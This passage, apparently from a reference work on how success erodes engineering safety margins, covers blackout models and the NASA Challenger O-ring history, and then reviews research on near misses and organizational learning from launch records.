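The example also assumes that the structure shows no damage before it fails. Suppose instead that it visibly cracks or sags whenever its factor is less than 15 percent above the minimum needed. Any structure that a 10 percent cut would bring down is within 11 percent of that minimum, so the previous version will always have shown damage, and a designer who stops cutting at the first sign of it never has a failure. If damage appears only within 5 percent of the minimum, a little under half of the fatal cuts follow visible damage.

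Smaller cuts give more warning before a failure. With 1 percent cuts, at least four versions show damage before one fails, even in the narrower zone. The warning helps only if people interpret the damage correctly. NASA misread it when it took partly eroded seals on the shuttle's boosters as evidence that the seals worked.

Monitoring can also warn of damage that nobody can see. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) sets out a method that uses newly measured stress cycles to keep updating an estimate of the stresses on a bridge. The method infers damage from the measured loading using a model of how damage grows, so it still relies on that model being right.

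### When failures restore the margin

The example ends with the first failure, but in practice engineers strengthen the next version and carry on. Suppose they respond to each failure by restoring as much margin as five cuts removed, then resume cutting after each success. Five successes will then follow each failure before the next one, so in the long run one version in six will fail.

This failure rate depends on how much margin the engineers restore, not on how strong the structure needs to be. If they restore ten cuts' worth, one version in eleven fails. If research makes the structure stronger, they cut further before the next failure, and the rate returns to what it was. The pattern lasts only as long as they treat each failure as a setback. If they treated it as a measurement of the structure's limit, they would stop cutting before they reached that point again.

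Electric grids provide a more realistic case, because they never stop growing and their operators have to repair them after every failure. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, simulated this process with a computer model called OPA, named after the three institutions that developed it. A later version repeats these steps for each simulated day:

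1. Demand grows slightly, at a rate equal to about 2 percent a year, and also varies at random from day to day.
2. Each transmission line has a very small chance of failing at random, so on about nine days in ten none does. If a line fails, the program adjusts the power stations' output to keep supplying customers through the remaining lines.
3. Any line that becomes overloaded in the process may also fail, with a fixed probability. The program adjusts the output again and repeats this step until no more lines fail. The demand left unserved is the size of the blackout.
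4. If there was a blackout, the program raises the capacity of the lines involved, by 7 percent in this version. It also adds generating capacity when the reserve falls below 20 percent.

The average load on the lines settles at about 70 percent of their capacity, which corresponds to an average factor of safety of roughly 1.4. Blackouts are rare while the grid has plenty of spare capacity, so few lines get upgraded and growing demand uses up the margin. Blackouts then become frequent, and the upgrades that follow restore the margin.

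The risk of a large blackout rises unevenly as load increases. Dobson and colleagues show why with a simpler model of 1,000 identical components, each of which fails if its load exceeds 1. Every failure adds 0.0004 to the load on each component. When the components are closer to their limit, that addition causes more of them to fail.

| Average load | Further failures caused by each failure, on average | Chance that nothing fails |
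|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% |

At an average load of 0.6, a chain of failures usually stops quickly. At 0.9, there is an 80 percent chance that all 1,000 components fail. The change happens around 0.8, which Dobson and colleagues call the critical point, where each failure causes one more on average. An operator who raised the load from 0.6 toward 0.8 would mostly see no failures or small ones, and could easily assume that the next increase would do as little harm.

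Dobson and colleagues also tried to prevent small blackouts in the grid model by stopping overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, which corresponds to more skilful operation. Small blackouts became less common, but after the simulated grid had adjusted, large ones were more common than before. They compare this to putting out small forest fires, which lets brush build up so that a fire that does spread becomes enormous.

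The grid model is only partly an example of success-driven erosion. Success does not cause the growth in demand, which continues at the same rate whether or not there are blackouts. Success matters because lines in the model are upgraded only after they have been part of a blackout. Dobson and colleagues think success also erodes margins more directly in real grids, because when blackouts are few, it is economical to send more power through the existing lines.

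### How well the grid model fits the blackout record

The main evidence for the model is the sizes of real blackouts. In North American data for 1984 to 1998, Dobson and colleagues found that the frequency of blackouts fell with size roughly as a power law. In such a law, the probability of a blackout larger than x is about

P(size > x) ≈ K / x^α

where K and α are constants. If α is 1, blackouts ten times as large are one-tenth as frequent, so the large ones do about as much total harm as the small ones. Under the exponential law that applies when failures are independent, very large blackouts would be too rare to matter. The grid model produced a similar power law on two test networks, and other researchers have found power laws in data from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

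*Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, 2019) compared the OPA model with records from the grid of western North America. It used three versions of the network with different levels of detail, measured in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. With 1,553 and 2,504 buses, the model matched both the amount of demand lost and the number of lines that failed in each blackout.

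The model failed badly with 19,402 buses. More than half the lines in this version were on branches with no alternative route, and the model had treated them like lines in the well-connected center. The researchers got a good fit by reducing an overloaded branch line's probability of failure to a tenth of its original value. They had a physical reason for reducing it, but they chose the amount to match the data, so this fit is weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

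In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen analyzed the same North American database with four more years of data. They confirmed the power law for blackout sizes, with α equal to 1, but two of their findings count against the theory behind the model. About 30 percent of the blackouts happened in July and August, and there were more long gaps between blackouts than the theory predicts.

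A power law can have other causes. Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, show that blackout sizes could follow a power law because city sizes do. In their model, adding capacity reduces K but generally leaves α unchanged, so large blackouts become rarer but not negligible. The power law appears in this model without anyone trimming margins. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, found that the shape of the distribution depends on the rules for overloaded lines. Under some rules, nearly every blackout is either very small or very large. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) concludes that there is not enough statistical evidence that real grids organize themselves as Dobson and colleagues propose.

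We therefore cannot tell from blackout sizes whether growth and repair keep real grids near their limit. Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to the balance in their model. But part of the mechanism is easier to observe. In *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008) cite cases in which companies soon used upgrades meant to improve reliability to sell more power. They compare this with widening a congested road, which then fills up again.

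Ren and colleagues also simulated a grid whose engineers apply the n−1 criterion, a standard rule that the loss of any single line on a list must not overload another. The engineers check the grid against this rule repeatedly as demand grows and upgrade any line that fails the check, so upgrades continue even during long periods without blackouts. But the rule covers only the loss of one line at a time, and large blackouts usually involve a long series of failures that nobody had listed.

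## How NASA trimmed its margins before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* blamed the loss on the seals in one joint of the right-hand solid rocket booster, which failed to keep hot gas inside.

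After each flight, the boosters came down in the sea, and technicians took them apart and examined the seals. These inspections gave engineers evidence that they would not get from a standing bridge. By January 1986, NASA had recovered boosters from 23 flights. On 14 of those flights, at least one seal in a main joint showed erosion, soot or marks of heat. In the margin-cutting example, a designer who stops cutting at the first visible damage never has a failure, but NASA kept flying after it saw damage.

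### What a success implies for the next attempt

In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) described three ways that people who repeat a risky task can interpret each success. One interpretation is that success does not change the chance of failure, just as a coin that has landed heads is no more or less likely to do so again. Another is that success makes failure more likely, because people relax and economize. The third is that success makes failure less likely, because it shows that the people are competent and the equipment is sound.

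Starbuck and Milliken argue that NASA acted as though its successful flights showed competence. After the accident, observers concluded from the same flights that success had made NASA careless.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A run of successful flights can reasonably raise people's confidence in the next one and also lead them to decisions that make it more dangerous, as in the margin-cutting example.

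Engineers removed faults from the shuttle as they gained experience with it. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the main engines, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. But he also found that NASA had loosened its rules for certifying engine parts, which reduced some safety margins even as reliability improved in other respects.

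The observers knew the outcome. If NASA had waited for warmer weather and then introduced a better joint, historians might now cite its handling of the damaged seals as an example of careful learning.

### Fine-tuning and acclimatization

Fine-tuning begins with a division of labor between engineers and managers. Engineers don't know exactly what a new machine will have to withstand, so they add margin. Managers answer for cost, schedule and output, and a margin that has never been needed looks to them like waste. Both groups want the machine to work, but their goals partly conflict.

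Each successful flight strengthens the managers' case, because they can point to it when engineers warn about what might happen. Someone then proposes a small change for a plausible reason, such as a lighter part that lets the shuttle carry more cargo. If the next flight succeeds, the altered shuttle becomes the starting point for another change.

Several such changes are usually under way at once. If the machine behaves differently, nobody can tell which change was responsible, and after a success, all of them seem justified. Starbuck and Milliken conclude that fine-tuning lowers the chance of success and continues until a serious failure occurs.

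Acclimatization here means the gradual loss of alarm at a signal that people have often seen without harm. NASA's lists of critical items contributed to it. An item was rated Criticality 1 if its failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and Criticality 1R if it had a backup and the failure of both could do the same. The lists were long, and nearly every item on them worked on nearly every flight, so being listed no longer made an item stand out.

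It is sometimes right to become less alarmed by a repeated warning. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, it is reasonable to ignore it at breakfast because the cause is known. Becoming less alarmed about the shuttle seals was reasonable only if engineers understood the damage well enough to know that it would stay harmless.

### The Titan precedent and the second ring

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. At each joint, the edge of one segment (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped slot (the clevis) on the next. Two rubber O-rings ran around the joint to close the gap between the tang and clevis, and putty protected the rings from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the putty toward the first ring, compressing the air in between and forcing the ring into the gap.

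Morton Thiokol won the contract to build the shuttle's boosters in 1973, mainly because its price was low. To save money and avoid new problems, it based the design on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. According to the Rogers Commission, the joints in the shuttle's boosters differed from the Titan's in several ways.

| | Titan III | Shuttle booster |
|---|---|---|
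| Protection from hot gas | Insulation of adjoining segments fitted tightly together | Putty filled the gap in the insulation |
| O-rings | One, not intended to take the main force of the gas | Two, the first intended to take it |
| Tang | Shorter | Longer, to hold two rings, and easier to bend |
| Making the rings | Molded in one piece | Glued from sections, with up to five joins |
| Use of the case | One flight | Up to 20 flights |

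NASA's selection officials praised the second O-ring because it made the joint more reliable and let technicians check the seals cheaply. Fitting it required a longer tang, which bent more under pressure. The second ring could back up a faulty first ring, but the longer tang made the joint more likely to open and disable both.

Thiokol's first design had placed the two O-rings on different surfaces, so that one fault was less likely to affect both. With NASA's agreement, the company later put both on the same kind of surface, because the pins needed for the original design might have popped out at ignition and the new arrangement made assembly easier. Thiokol also loosened the fit slightly because it had to assemble the test motors on their sides, whereas builders had always assembled the Titan upright.

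### Joint rotation

In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The steel held, so the case had the required margin against bursting. But instruments between the O-rings showed that the joint had opened, by as much as 0.052 inches according to a Thiokol engineer. The company's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the joint.

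Engineers called this movement joint rotation. Pressure makes a thin steel cylinder bulge outward by roughly

u = pr² / Et

where p is the pressure, r is the radius, E is the stiffness of the steel and t is the thickness of the wall. The thicker steel at a joint bulges less than the wall beside it, so the metal bends and the tang and clevis tilt apart. The rings then have to fill a wider gap just as the gas reaches them.

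Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977 Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a redesigned tang. Marshall engineers warned in memos in 1978 and 1979 that hot gas could leak and that the second ring could lose contact with the metal. When Ray visited O-ring makers in 1979, one company told him that the gap was larger than any it had seen.

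A NASA review committee raised further doubts in 1980. To check the seals after assembly, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings and watched whether the pressure held. The committee pointed out that this pushed the first ring the wrong way, so at ignition the gas would have to move it across its groove before the ring could seal. It also recommended full-scale tests with the fuel at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA replied that the tests already done or planned were enough. It had also fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal pieces that tightened the joint.

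### The loss of the backup

In November 1980, NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, a rating for critical parts with a backup. But it noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the second O-ring as a backup once pressure passed about 40 percent of the expected maximum. The shuttle first flew in April 1981.

After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring could not be relied on after the joint opened. On December 17 they changed the joint's classification to Criticality 1, which conflicted with a NASA rule that most shuttle systems must be able to survive a failure. Headquarters waived the rule for the joint on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two managers told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver to let the flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

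The written justification cited the Titan's success with a single-ring joint and described the shuttle's joint as basically the same, although the Titan's ring had tight insulation in front of it and a shorter tang around it. Many managers also kept treating the second ring as a backup. They thought it would fail only if several of the joint's dimensions were at their worst at the same time, but neither the list nor the waiver included this qualification.

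The sixth flight was also the first with a lighter booster case. Starbuck and Milliken list lighter casings and higher thrust among the ways NASA gave up safety margin to carry more cargo. The bulge formula shows why these changes might affect the seals. In a hypothetical case, a wall 3 percent thinner under 3 percent more pressure would bulge about 6 percent more. Tests did not settle the matter. Thiokol's first measurement on a lightweight case showed movement of 0.030 inches, less than in 1977, but Marshall's engineers disputed the company's figures. The two sides were still arranging a referee test when Challenger flew.

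### Damage on successive flights

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one by 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion inspectors ever found on the first ring of a field joint, which crews assembled at the launch site. The table gives the main later incidents, including some in the joint between the case and the nozzle. Under the flight codes NASA adopted in 1984, 41-B was the tenth flight and 51-L, Challenger's last, was the twenty-fifth.

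| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov. 1981 | 70°F | First ring of a field joint eroded 0.053 in. | Headquarters' review of the next flight did not cover it |
| 41-B | Feb. 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted some erosion on future flights |
| 51-C | Jan. 1985 | 53°F | Soot passed the first ring in two field joints; heat reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
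| 51-B | Apr. 1985 | 75°F | A first ring in a nozzle joint eroded 0.171 in. and never sealed; the second eroded 0.032 in. | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
| 61-A | Oct. 1985 | 75°F | Soot passed rings in two field joints; a nozzle ring eroded | Headquarters' review of the next flight did not mention it |
| 61-C | Jan. 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Challenger flew 16 days later |

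Higher pressure in the leak test was one likely reason the damage increased. At low pressure, the putty alone could hold the air, so a faulty ring could pass the test. Technicians therefore raised the pressure enough to blow air through the putty. The air left holes that could focus hot gas on one spot of the ring at ignition, even if the ring was sound.

The Rogers Commission found nozzle joint damage on 12 percent of flights when the joints were tested at 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100, and 88 percent at 200. Field joints had one incident in the first nine flights. The commission wrote that over half of flights had field joint damage after the test pressure for those joints rose to 200 on flight 41-B, but its flight table shows erosion, soot or heat marks on only six of 15.

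These figures do not isolate the effect of the leak test. The lighter case first flew in April 1983. That summer, new putty replaced the old kind, which its maker had stopped producing, and the leak test pressure for the field joints began to rise. The damage became frequent with flight 41-B, which was also colder than any earlier flight. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, studied the history in April 1984 and suspected the leak test rather than the putty, but with so many changes in less than a year, the flight record alone was not enough to confirm his suspicion. Starbuck and Milliken's point about simultaneous changes applies to this period.

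### What engineers learned in 1985

On flight 51-C in January 1985, hot gas got past the first ring of a field joint for the first time. In most earlier cases of erosion, a jet of gas had burned a ring that was already sealing the joint. This time gas escaped past rings before they sealed, as it had in a nozzle joint on flight 41-D the previous August. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly described a race between erosion and sealing, in which the ring loses material while still moving into place.

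An O-ring springs back into shape more slowly when it is cold. In tests that Thiokol reported in June, engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100 degrees the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. They estimated that the second ring could reliably act as a backup only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

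Engineers opened the nozzle joint from flight 51-B later that month, and what they found led Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, to impose the launch constraint. A launch constraint formally required NASA to resolve a problem, or show that it would not recur, before flying. Mulloy waived it for all six flights before Challenger's last. He told the commission that the constraint required him to check whether new damage was still within NASA's experience.

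Some engineers became more worried. In July, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could kill the crew. In August, Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good second seal in the field joints was most critical, but that the shuttle was safe to fly if technicians used the 200-pound leak test. The company set up a task force and listed 43 possible designs for the field joint. In October, Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" because the team could not get the support it needed.

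In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open in NASA's problem-tracking system. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problems, though its engineers were still trying to solve them. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the O-ring problem as closed. Mulloy later said that this was an error and that he had rejected Thiokol's proposal.

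### The temperature comparison

On the night before the launch, managers and engineers discussed whether the cold would harm the seals. They compared temperatures only for the flights with damage, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees and showed no clear pattern. When the commission included every flight, it found field joint damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above.

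If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. This figure, calculated for this reference, somewhat overstates the evidence because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data. Many warm flights also had nozzle joint damage. Still, the pattern was a strong reason to investigate, and the commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis.

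Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Although launching a shuttle was a familiar task, the 24 earlier flights gave little direct evidence about a launch that cold.

### Feynman's objection to a "safety factor of three"

NASA officials had a numerical argument for accepting the damage. On flight 51-C, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. The officials concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three.

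Feynman thought NASA was misusing the term "safety factor" because the designers had expected no O-ring erosion. He imagined a new bridge in which a crack runs one-third of the way through a beam under the expected load. The bridge has not collapsed, but its design has failed because the beam was not supposed to crack, so it does not have a safety factor of three.

Richard Feynman compared treating earlier successful flights as evidence of safety to playing Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort before the next. The O-ring erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understood, so nobody could be confident that it would not be three times deeper next time.

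Thiokol had a mathematical model of O-ring erosion. It assumed that the depth of erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent chosen to fit data on a similar material. Feynman pointed out that some data points lay at twice the fitted curve and others at half. The model was the basis for the claim that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. If actual erosion could be twice the predicted depth, it could reach 0.180 inches.

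The size of the margin also depended on which comparison officials chose. Mulloy told the commission that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, and the worst field joint erosion so far was 0.053 inches, which gives a safety factor of about 2.4. A commission staff member reminded him that earlier reviews had compared the predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches with a test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which gives a margin of about 5 percent.

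The nozzle ring on flight 51-B then lost 0.171 inches, more than either limit. Mulloy answered that the ring had probably been faulty from the start, and that the model applied only to rings that sealed. This may well have been true, but it meant that the margin existed only if the ring sealed in time, and cold weather made that doubtful.

Engineers sometimes let a machine run with known damage. Feynman mentions that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, was considering rules that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow. The credit would apply only to thoroughly tested materials, with proven models and within a known range of experience, and NASA had none of these for the O-rings.

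### Was there a margin to erode?

The Rogers Commission wrote that the problem began with the faulty design of the joint. Pressure opened the joint in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, and Ray asked for a redesign that year. On this reading, NASA flew with a margin that had never been adequate, rather than trimming a good one until it was gone, and took a long time to find that out. The Dee Bridge was similar, since successful girders had hidden a weakness that was there from the start.

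Of these changes to the joint and its testing, only the lighter case looks like a plain trade of strength for cargo. But NASA was already testing it in 1980, before the first flight, so successful flights cannot have been the original reason for it. That also weakens it as evidence that success eroded the margins. As for the other changes, NASA raised the leak test pressure to try to find faulty seals, switched putty because the old product was discontinued, and added margin with larger rings and thicker shims.

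Success clearly changed how much damage NASA would accept. At first, NASA expected that gas would not touch the O-rings. By 1984 managers allowed for erosion of up to 0.090 inches, and in 1985 they accepted soot beyond the first ring because earlier flights had returned safely. NASA also flew in colder weather. The joint's capacity may have stayed much the same while managers tolerated conditions that left less of it in reserve.

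The main engines are a better example of a margin that NASA cut. Under the original rule, two sample engines each had to run twice as long as the engine NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied the rule to separate parts, including the turbine blades of a fuel pump. Inspectors found the earliest cracks in the blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A factor of two would have set the limit at about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375.

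NASA defended its 1,900-second limit as cautious because it was half the 3,800 seconds that one turbine had run without cracks. Feynman replied that two other turbines, run at least as long, had 17 cracked blades between them. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA then argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, and by this standard no blade had failed.

Here a success did help to reduce a safety factor, because NASA relied on one turbine's long run without cracks to justify the limit. Heavier cargo was also about to require more engine power, and at the higher level the blades were thought to crack in about half the time. Feynman acknowledged that cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades without losing a blade. All of the engines worked on Challenger's last flight.

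### Does fine-tuning explain too much?

The claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is hard to disprove unless someone sets a time limit. People adjust every machine that stays in use, so a historian can describe the adjustments before any failure as fine-tuning, and if a machine hasn't failed, a supporter can say the process isn't finished.

The claim that only a disaster stops margin cutting is also too strong as a generalization. A team that measures its margin can stop cutting before the limit, and a team that sees damage can restore what it removed. Thiokol's task force was trying to restore margin in 1985, but it moved too slowly. Challenger shows that a warning may not be enough to stop the cutting, but one case cannot establish that only a disaster will.

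A more useful test would start with a complete list of a program's changes, before the researcher knows which machines failed. Engineers who did not know the outcome could judge whether each change added margin, removed it or did neither. If Starbuck and Milliken are right, cuts to margin should become more common after a run of successes, even when budgets and schedules stay the same, and rarer after trouble. Researchers cannot run this test on the O-ring history, because the pressures on the program kept changing and most of the known changes were not simple cuts.

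Acclimatization better explains how people argued. Reviewers at headquarters saw an 18-page analysis of the damage on flight 51-C condensed into a single chart, which called the risk acceptable and left out temperature. The commission found that later reviewers often dismissed erosion because it was within past experience. But acclimatization does not explain the earliest stage. When headquarters held a review after the first erosion, reviewers did not consider the damage, so there was no initial alarm at that level to wear off.

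### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the history of NASA's decisions and came to reject the explanation accepted at the time. She found a process she calls the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable.

In her account, engineers notice that a part does not behave as its designers predicted. They analyze it by the usual methods, conclude that the risk is acceptable and record the decision. The next time it happens, they compare it with the case they already accepted. If it is slightly worse but still seems explainable, they accept that too. Nobody has to break a rule or knowingly give up safety, because the group's idea of normal behavior has changed.

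Fine-tuning is a more open trade-off than normalization. Engineers want margin, managers want output, and each side knows roughly what it is asking the other to give up. Making a rocket case lighter is a natural example. Accepting O-ring erosion, which nobody wanted, fits normalization better.

The two theories imply different evidence in other cases. Fine-tuning should produce changes to the machine, usually after successes, and records of people weighing margin against cost or output. Normalization can occur without changes to the machine, but it requires an unexpected fault that does no harm, and the records should contain technical arguments that the fault is safe.

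If engineers and managers are fine-tuning, they should keep disagreeing with each other, whereas if the group has normalized a fault, most members should agree that it is acceptable, and an outsider should be more surprised by it than they are. Relieving cost and schedule pressure should slow fine-tuning but may do little to change a standard based on years of precedent.

The O-ring record supports parts of both. The series of erosion limits, each with its own test or calculation, looks like normalization. So does Boisjoly's statement in his July memo that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure. By his account, the people working on the joint had shared a view he now thought was wrong.

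The persistent dissent counts against a simple version of Vaughan's theory. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), a review of an insider's account, describes informed, well-supported concern among Thiokol's engineers in the months before the accident. Ray and his colleagues at Marshall had objected since 1977. But the disagreement was not always between engineers and managers, contrary to what the fine-tuning theory would suggest. In 1984 Marshall told Thiokol that the joint needed design changes, but Thiokol's engineers did not agree that a change was mandatory.

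On the eve of the launch, the division between managers and engineers was much closer to the one Starbuck and Milliken describe. Thiokol first advised against launching below 53 degrees, but its managers reversed that advice while its engineers continued to object. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' opposition or the recent history of the seals, and probably would not have launched if they had.

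Neither theory fully explains that ignorance. Officials who had never heard of a fault could not have grown used to it or weighed it against the schedule. They did know that 24 flights had returned. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Slater and Pomeroy, 2024) criticizes explanations that rely on a single cause, such as normalization of deviance, and examines the system as a whole instead. Top officials did not get a more accurate picture from the numbers available to them either. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA preferred design judgment to quantitative risk analysis, and Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

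## Whether success lowers caution and failure restores it

Case histories that begin with disasters cannot show how often success makes people less careful. Comparing what people or organizations do after different recent results is more informative. Psychologists have done this with near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and management researchers have done it with the records of whole industries.

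### How people judge a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the fictional manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in some versions the mission succeeded, in others it failed, and in others it ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed significantly lower.

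Ratings based on the quality of the decisions should have been the same in every version. If anything, the lucky manager deserved more criticism than the successful one, because the trouble had exposed a flaw. Dillon and Tinsley call this a missed chance to learn for both the manager and the organization.

Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the riskier option.

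Dillon and Tinsley found that the situation felt less dangerous to these participants, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. If they had been learning from the near misses in the ordinary statistical way, they would have taken more risk because they had lowered that estimate. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people feel risk through association but calculate it by applying rules. An engineer could therefore report the same probability of failure as last year and still be more relaxed about it.

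In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) defined a near miss more narrowly, as a good outcome that depended on chance. They excluded last-minute rescues, in which a crew's skill might justify confidence. Their experiments covered a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. The participants ranged from people who knew little about such hazards to experts.

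The effect depended on how people interpreted the near miss. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" the next time and take more risk, according to the abstract quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015). Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful. For example, a homeowner could describe the same storm by saying that the roof held, which encourages risk, or that a falling tree missed the roof by a yard, which encourages caution.

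In related experiments by the same group, people who knew about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters.

Findings from outside the laboratory are less consistent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agriculture students in Ireland, reviews the research on farmers. In some studies, farmers who had a near miss became more averse to risk, though the effect could weaken over time. In others, they came to think that serious injury was less likely and that they had more control.

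*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes how Californians responded to aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Residents who had suffered little damage in the earthquake tended to expect little harm from aftershocks. Some of that confidence may have been reasonable. A house that survives a strong earthquake has in effect been proof-tested, and it should survive a weaker one unless the first damaged it.

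These experiments are most relevant to damage that people can see, such as the eroded O-rings on the shuttle. They support the idea that people get used to a repeated warning sign, but a bridge that has stood for thirty years without visible damage gives no such sign. The participants also made imagined choices with nothing at stake, and none of them had to decide how much steel to remove from a design. The results make it more plausible that success erodes safety margins, but they do not measure that erosion.

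### What launch records show

Rockets fail often enough for researchers to compare organizations statistically. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined how past successes and failures affected later launches. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 failed, or about 9 percent.

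Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, a method that relates the odds of an outcome, here a failed launch, to features of the organization's record. Organizations that had already suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. The researchers also estimated how fast the benefit of experience faded. A simple version of such a model is

Kₜ = δKₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where K is the stock of knowledge in year t, e is the new experience gained that year, and δ is the share of old knowledge that lasts from one year to the next. Their estimates of this share were 89 percent for knowledge from failures and 34 percent for knowledge from successes.

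If these rates stayed constant, half of the knowledge from a failure would be lost after about six years, and half of the knowledge from a success after about eight months. Only 3 percent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after thirty years. Nobody has estimated the rate for bridge engineers, but if they retained 89 percent each year, they would lose most of a lesson long before a generation retired.

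Two shuttle flights illustrate how differently organizations respond to success and failure. In 2002, foam insulation came off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. In January 2003, foam struck the wing of Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its seven crew members. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

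The evidence about success is weaker. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, but did not rule it out in other settings. An organization can learn little from success without becoming careless. If success eroded margins strongly enough to outweigh any learning, a run of good launches would make the next failure more likely. strategy+business mentions this only as a possibility. The launch records contain results but not design changes, so they cannot show whether anyone reduced a margin.

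The comparison of failures may be misleading. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, created artificial records in which nobody learned anything. The statistical models common in this field still produced strong evidence of learning from failure when applied to those records.

Suppose every launch has a 10 percent chance of failing, regardless of how the organization's earlier launches went. Organizations whose first launch failed have a failure rate of 100 percent so far, and on their next launch it will average 10 percent. A model that compares each organization with its own past would show a large improvement, although the risk never changed.

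Researchers in this field usually relate performance to the running total of past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* proposes looking instead at the few attempts right after each failure. In tests on simulated records, this method detected learning when it was present and correctly found none when it was absent. When Bennett and Snyder applied improved models to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure.

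They did not reanalyze the launch data, so they have not refuted Madsen and Desai. Surgeons and launch organizations also differ in ways that might matter, since a single failed launch can ground a rocket for months while engineers look for the cause. But anyone who relies on the launch study now needs to know whether its result holds under the improved method. The committee that gave the paper the journal's best paper award called the problem "a fundamental methodological flaw" in a widely used method, according to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026).

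### How long organizations stay careful

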